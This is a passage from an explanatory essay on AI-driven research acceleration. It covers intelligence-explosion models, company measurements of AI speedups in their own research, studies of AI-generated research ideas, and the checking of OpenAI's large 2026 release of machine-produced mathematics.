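| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results in all these rows qualitatively similar. But 0.89 is below 1, which means that even unlimited thinking could not overcome a fixed supply of computing. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort could increase roughly 300-fold at most. That is still a large increase, but the first model's main estimate is above 1 and implies no limit.

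If the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires a + b to exceed 1, as in Ord's version of the research equation. If the elasticity is below 1, b alone has to exceed 1. A b above 1 would mean that ideas become so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. The two estimates may define the categories differently, and an error that stayed the same every year wouldn't change the elasticity. But if the ratio changed over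 time, both results could be wrong. The second result is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls these findings inconclusive.

### Learning from small experiments

The second model's forecast is less pessimistic if researchers can learn from small experiments. If results carry over from AI models a thousandth of the full size, the same computing power can run a thousand times as many experiments. But a one-off gain like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the experiments would have to keep getting smaller to keep up with a growing number of artificial researchers. More efficient algorithms don't help in this model, because they improve full-size training and experiments by the same proportion.

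Chan and colleagues don't know which model is closer to the truth. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and more research might improve those predictions. But small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between a strong model supervised by a weak one and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large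 as the ones Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if neither computing power nor data limited it. They assume that AI does all the research and that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to software quality, A. The growth rate of A then rises with A to the power a + b − 1. They put this exponent at 0.39 by averaging estimates for three areas of AI research.

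1. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes only 76 per cent as long.
2. For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double about 8.5 times.
3. At the recent pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings, each shorter than the last, take about 17 months.

With a tenfold speedup, a year of AI progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. That would be a major change, but compressing a century into a day would require a speedup factor of 36,525, which is more than 3,600 times as large.

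If the equation held indefinitely, progress would reach that speed too, passing 36,525 times today's pace after about 19 months and becoming infinite about 23 minutes later. As with Solomonoff's equation, nobody should take the last part of the curve literally. A century of doublings every 4.5 months is 267 doublings, which would make software about 10⁸⁰ times as efficient, a factor roughly equal to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Software is unlikely to have that much room for improvement. Chan and colleagues say that the returns must eventually fall, though nobody knows how far progress could go first.

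Even the first tenfold increase is uncertain. Progress accelerates only if r, which is a divided by 1 − b, exceeds 1. The central estimates for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of them the 90 per cent range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some software improvements work much better on larger models, so they may help less if the hardware stays the same. On the other hand, the calculation counts better AI only as more researchers. If one brilliant researcher can solve problems that any number of mediocre ones can't, better AI would help more than the calculation implies.

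The average estimate of a is also surprisingly high, at 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead assume that duplicated work reduces a to 0.75. With their value and the same r, the exponent falls from 0.39 to 0.21, and progress takes about 30 months rather than 17 to become ten times faster.

### How long one round takes

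The calculation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to train and test a new model before it can help design the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, that minimum limits how fast progress can become.

Training is the most obvious delay. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more. A 90-day run would have to be 90 times shorter for even one round to fit into a day. Even if a whole round took only an hour, a century of progress in a day would require software to become about 2,000 times more efficient in every round.

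Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient. Some loops can take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software that connects a model to its tools. But Ord thinks the gains from such changes would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print the finest chips could take decades.

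Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over from people, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the loop could get no shorter. Progress would eventually level off as AI approached some other limit. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, because the rate of improvement alone doesn't show which kind of growth is happening.

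### Fifty-two times faster at one task

AI companies have started to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

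These numbers measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast the model works or Anthropic makes progress. In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Even if a company made half of its work 52 times faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to just under twofold.

Broader measures show smaller gains. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024, and Claude had written most of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 research staff in March 2026, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.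 Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's measurement, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

Yet in its system card of September 2026, a report published with a new model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. All these figures are the company's own measurements. Still, Amdahl's law predicts this contrast. Anthropic says that reviewing code has become a bottleneck, because people can't read it as fast as Claude writes it.

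Choosing what to do next may be another bottleneck. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had chosen badly, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged the suggestions. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases where the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

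In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Needing human help can limit the speedup, because a task that takes an agent minutes still takes a day if the agent has to wait until the next morning for help.

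### Whether the loop sustains itself

Faster research starts an explosion only if each improvement also makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call AI progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or computing power for training. Two of them wrote in a post for METR (2026) that different definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. Some people use the term whenever AI contributes to AI research, and others only when AI does all of it, but neither condition guarantees that progress will keep accelerating.

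The test multiplies three numbers:

- how much more efficient algorithms become, in the long run, when research effort rises by 1 per cent
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people add more staff or chips.

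To apply this test, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent per point, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for a 15 per cent gain.

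By this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough, although it has been getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues call it a rough calculation and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Productivity estimates from staff are a weak basis for such a calculation because, as Anthropic notes, developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the cost of running AI researchers.

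Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it might not stay strong enough. If AI can improve only some of the processes that training depends on, progress will speed up for a while and then stall until AI learns to improve the others. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

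Better AI brings in more revenue, which can relieve some of these bottlenecks by paying for more chips and data. But the explosion would then depend on more than software, and it would have to wait for people to make the chips.

### What AI researchers expect to run short of

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some researchers expected engineers to overcome it by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned that companies have to choose between using their chips for research and serving customers.

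Data came up as a limit in five interviews. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research partly allows this too, because agents can test whether a change works.

Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the difficulty was recognising good ideas, since AI can generate any number of ideas. One PhD student said that a few ideas matter enormously and most are mediocre, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem when they gave up on reasonable ideas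 too early.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen the newest systems and watched earlier objections be proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

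The interviews don't show which group is right. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they weren't a random sample. They also spoke before most of the progress that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, so some of their doubts about what AI can do may be outdated. Their concern about computing power is less likely to be outdated, because more capable artificial researchers would have more experiments to run.

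### From better AI to other technology

A software intelligence explosion could happen without a similar acceleration in the rest of technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones the economy needs. AI might become superhuman at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster, but improve much more slowly at tasks where good feedback is scarce. Ord makes the related point that even a system with unlimited computing power might not do well in fields where no program can judge its answers.

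Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or decades. But they acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators.

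## Whether imagination would become the limit

If those waits disappeared and anyone could test an idea within minutes at almost no cost, people in the world Drexler imagined would contribute only the request. But research would still involve having ideas, choosing among them, checking the results and putting them to use, and any of these steps could then slow it down. Imagination would be the only limit if ideas stayed scarce while the other steps became quick and easy.

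### The case for imagination

When trials are expensive, researchers mostly test ideas that will probably work. Suppose an idea has one chance in a thousand of succeeding and would be worth $1 million. If a trial costs $10,000, someone who tests a thousand such ideas spends $10 million to earn, on average, $1 million. At $10 a trial, the same search costs $10,000, so testing unlikely ideas becomes very profitable. Researchers then gain less from judging in advance which ideas will work and more from proposing ideas that nobody else would have tried.

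Competition strengthens this effect. If everyone has the same artificial researchers, people who ask the same question will get much the same answer, so the advantage will go to whoever asks a different one.

Imagination can also matter after the research is finished. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Somebody had to think of using lasers to read barcodes and send data through glass fibres before people could use them that way.

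This argument assumes that good ideas are scarce and that a trial shows clearly whether the result is right and worth having. Economists have challenged the first assumption, and recent experience in mathematics and software casts doubt on the second.

### More combinations than anyone can develop

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treated new ideas as combinations of old ones. He compared research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. With n ideas, the number of possible pairs is

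n(n − 1) / 2

so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas give 499,500. Ten times as many ideas make about a hundred times as many pairs. If researchers combine three ideas at a time, the number of combinations rises from 161,700 to 166 million.

A plant-breeding station can grow only so many crosses in a season. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to process them into usable form.

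Suppose researchers start with 100 ideas, develop 1,000 pairs a year, and get a useful new idea from one pair in a hundred. After a year they have 110 ideas, which make 5,995 pairs, or 1,045 more than before. They developed only 1,000 pairs in that time, so the backlog has grown by 45. The next year adds another 1,145 pairs, and the backlog grows by 145.

Working faster wouldn't clear the backlog of untested pairs. One trial in a hundred succeeds, and each success produces an idea that can be combined with all the others, so once there are more than 100 ideas, each trial creates more than one new pair on average. Researchers who worked 36,525 times faster would test pairs 36,525 times faster, but they would also create new pairs faster than they tested them. With 1,000 ideas, the backlog would shrink only if the success rate fell below about one in a thousand, which could happen if ideas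 get harder to find.

Some recent AI results in mathematics fit this description. Scientific American reported that the key step in an earlier result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

But the number of pairs doesn't measure their quality, and most pairs of ideas are useless. Jones, whose research equation appears in the economic models above, built on Weitzman's work by treating each combination as a recipe with a randomly drawn productivity. He agrees that the number of combinations is practically infinite and that people are limited by their ability to process them. The benefit of a longer search depends on how productivity varies across recipes. If it follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are rare, the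 best of 499,500 recipes is on average only about one and a half times as good as the best of 4,950. Someone who introduces a new kind of ingredient might then contribute more than a huge number of extra trials, so original thinking can remain valuable even when there are far more ideas than anyone can test.

### Ideas before and after the work

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts. They asked 49 researchers who work on language models and related software to write one idea each. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Then 79 experts scored the ideas without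 knowing their source, and rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ones.

A year later, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who each had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They spent 103 hours on average and could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. The table compares their scores with those the same ideas received before the experiments, on a scale of 1 to 10.

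| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Their scores also fell much more than those of the human ideas, and this difference is statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas were worse than the human ones. Scores given before the work mostly had little connection with scores given afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting tended to do worse on excitement later.

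The selection process may explain part of the drop. From thousands of ideas, the agent chose the few that a language model ranked highest, which favours ideas whose faults are hard to see. The human ideas did not go through this selection.

These results suggest that choosing ideas is harder than having them, at least while trials take so much work. At 103 hours per idea, testing all 4,000 ideas on one topic would take more than 200 working years. If artificial researchers could test them all in an afternoon, nobody would need to guess which were best, which supports the case that imagination would become the limit. The first study also found that only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct. This supports the same case, because further trials would soon have run out of new ideas to test.

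Yet somebody would still have to compare the 200 finished papers. Reviewers in the second study spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review, so at four reviews per paper, 200 papers would take 700 hours. Software could do some of the reviewing, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. A researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that human time will stop being a major constraint once models can evaluate and rank their own answers.

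Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than the models of 2026, and newer ones may repeat themselves less and choose better.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics provides a more recent test, without the delay of physical experiments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, some with several proofs or consequences of the same result, so they don't represent 722 solved problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

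OpenAI had no trouble finding questions to ask because it could draw on the imagination of mathematicians, who had spent decades building up a stock of open problems. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same general prompt. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open.

Producing the answers was also fairly cheap. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Neither figure includes the roughly nine in ten problems that the model failed to solve.

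Checking the results is taking much longer than producing them. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete, computer-checkable proof in Lean. People still have to read the other 58 per cent, roughly 216 results, or translate them into Lean. If a specialist needs a month to check each one, one person would need 18 years to check them all. A month of working hours is almost 60 times the three hours of computing that produced each result.

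Errors appeared almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. It withdrew all three on 7 October. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. These 17 manuscripts are a small share of the total, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. But an error in one result can invalidate others that depend on it. The release includes a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed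 by 10 October.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs not verified in Lean will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also calls on OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model couldn't solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems the model is good at.

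Lean confirms that a proof's conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but a person must still check that the code states the problem mathematicians meant. By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for the release as a whole. It is easy for some results, including the most celebrated one, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians use this function to study how prime numbers are distributed, and the model proved that it has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mismatch, and an outside programmer has repeated the check.

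In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the written proof, which people would learn from, still needs checking.

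OpenAI has continued to announce results faster than mathematicians can absorb them. On 26 October it claimed to have solved three more long-standing problems, and released the model's output for two of them. The third output is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

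Checking proofs may become easier. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, reported in November that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into a language like Lean, is changing the field. If software could do this for every proof, people would only have to check the statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

### Reading and using the results

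Even correct proofs are of little use to people who can't find or follow them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts was overwhelming.

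Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague had found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI's model had solved. But the paper was so hard to understand that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other mathematicians were more positive. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

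OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results. That is a reasonable use of money, but workshops and conferences can go only as fast as people can follow.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson doesn't know of any direct practical use for the results so far. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to analyse signals, but he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon because the improvement is tiny. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians would find new uses for the ideas once they understood them, some of them practical. He adds that people could leave the understanding to AI models too, if they were happy to. Progress would then not have to wait for human understanding, but people would have to trust technology based on mathematics that none of them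 understood.

### More code, few more releases

Software is easier to put to use than a theorem, and developers have had AI help for longer, so the later stages are easier to measure. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose output doubled and examined the load this put on human review. If a team spends a tenth of its working time reviewing code and keeps reviewing every change as carefully, doubling its output would raise that share to a fifth, and ten times the output would take up all of its time.

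Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

If Amdahl's law applied, these figures would mean that coding makes up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then increase the number of releases by only 56 per cent. The calculation is rough because 180 per cent is the highest figure in the study, and some of the extra activity may have gone into improving existing releases or into code that nobody intended to release. But a lack of imagination does not easily explain the gap. Developers had plenty of ideas to write code for, and more likely lacked time to review, test and decide what to release, or people who wanted the result.

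### Asking for things

The idea that imagination would become the limit is more plausible if "imagination" refers to goals. An AI system can search for a cure without anyone suggesting how the cure might work, but somebody has to want it. Such goals are plentiful, though. Most of the thousands of known rare diseases have no approved treatment, and it takes no originality to ask for one. The goals people already have could keep AI systems busy for a long time before anyone had to think of a new one.

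Imagination may become the limit sooner in mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. If that pace continued, famous questions would run out and posing good new ones would matter more, though people might not be the ones posing them. Some questions in the release were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae says OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

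This possibility is a problem for the claim that only imagination would remain as a limit. Its supporters already assume that artificial researchers could do all the thinking in research, including coming up with worthwhile questions. If machines can come up with those questions, human imagination is no longer the limit. If they can't, they probably can't judge which results are worthwhile either, so people would have to do that too.

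Machines can't settle what people want. After the October release, a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson notes that many people mocked this sentence, and he compares it to telling the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan that nobody had asked for his theorems. An unwanted theorem in pure mathematics does little harm, but people would have good reason to insist on being asked first about a new drug or organism.

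Deciding what to ask for takes time, however imaginative people are. If machines could do a century of development in a day, they could do about four years' worth in the hour someone spent choosing the next request. Twenty-four such decisions, each depending on the result of the last, would take the whole day.
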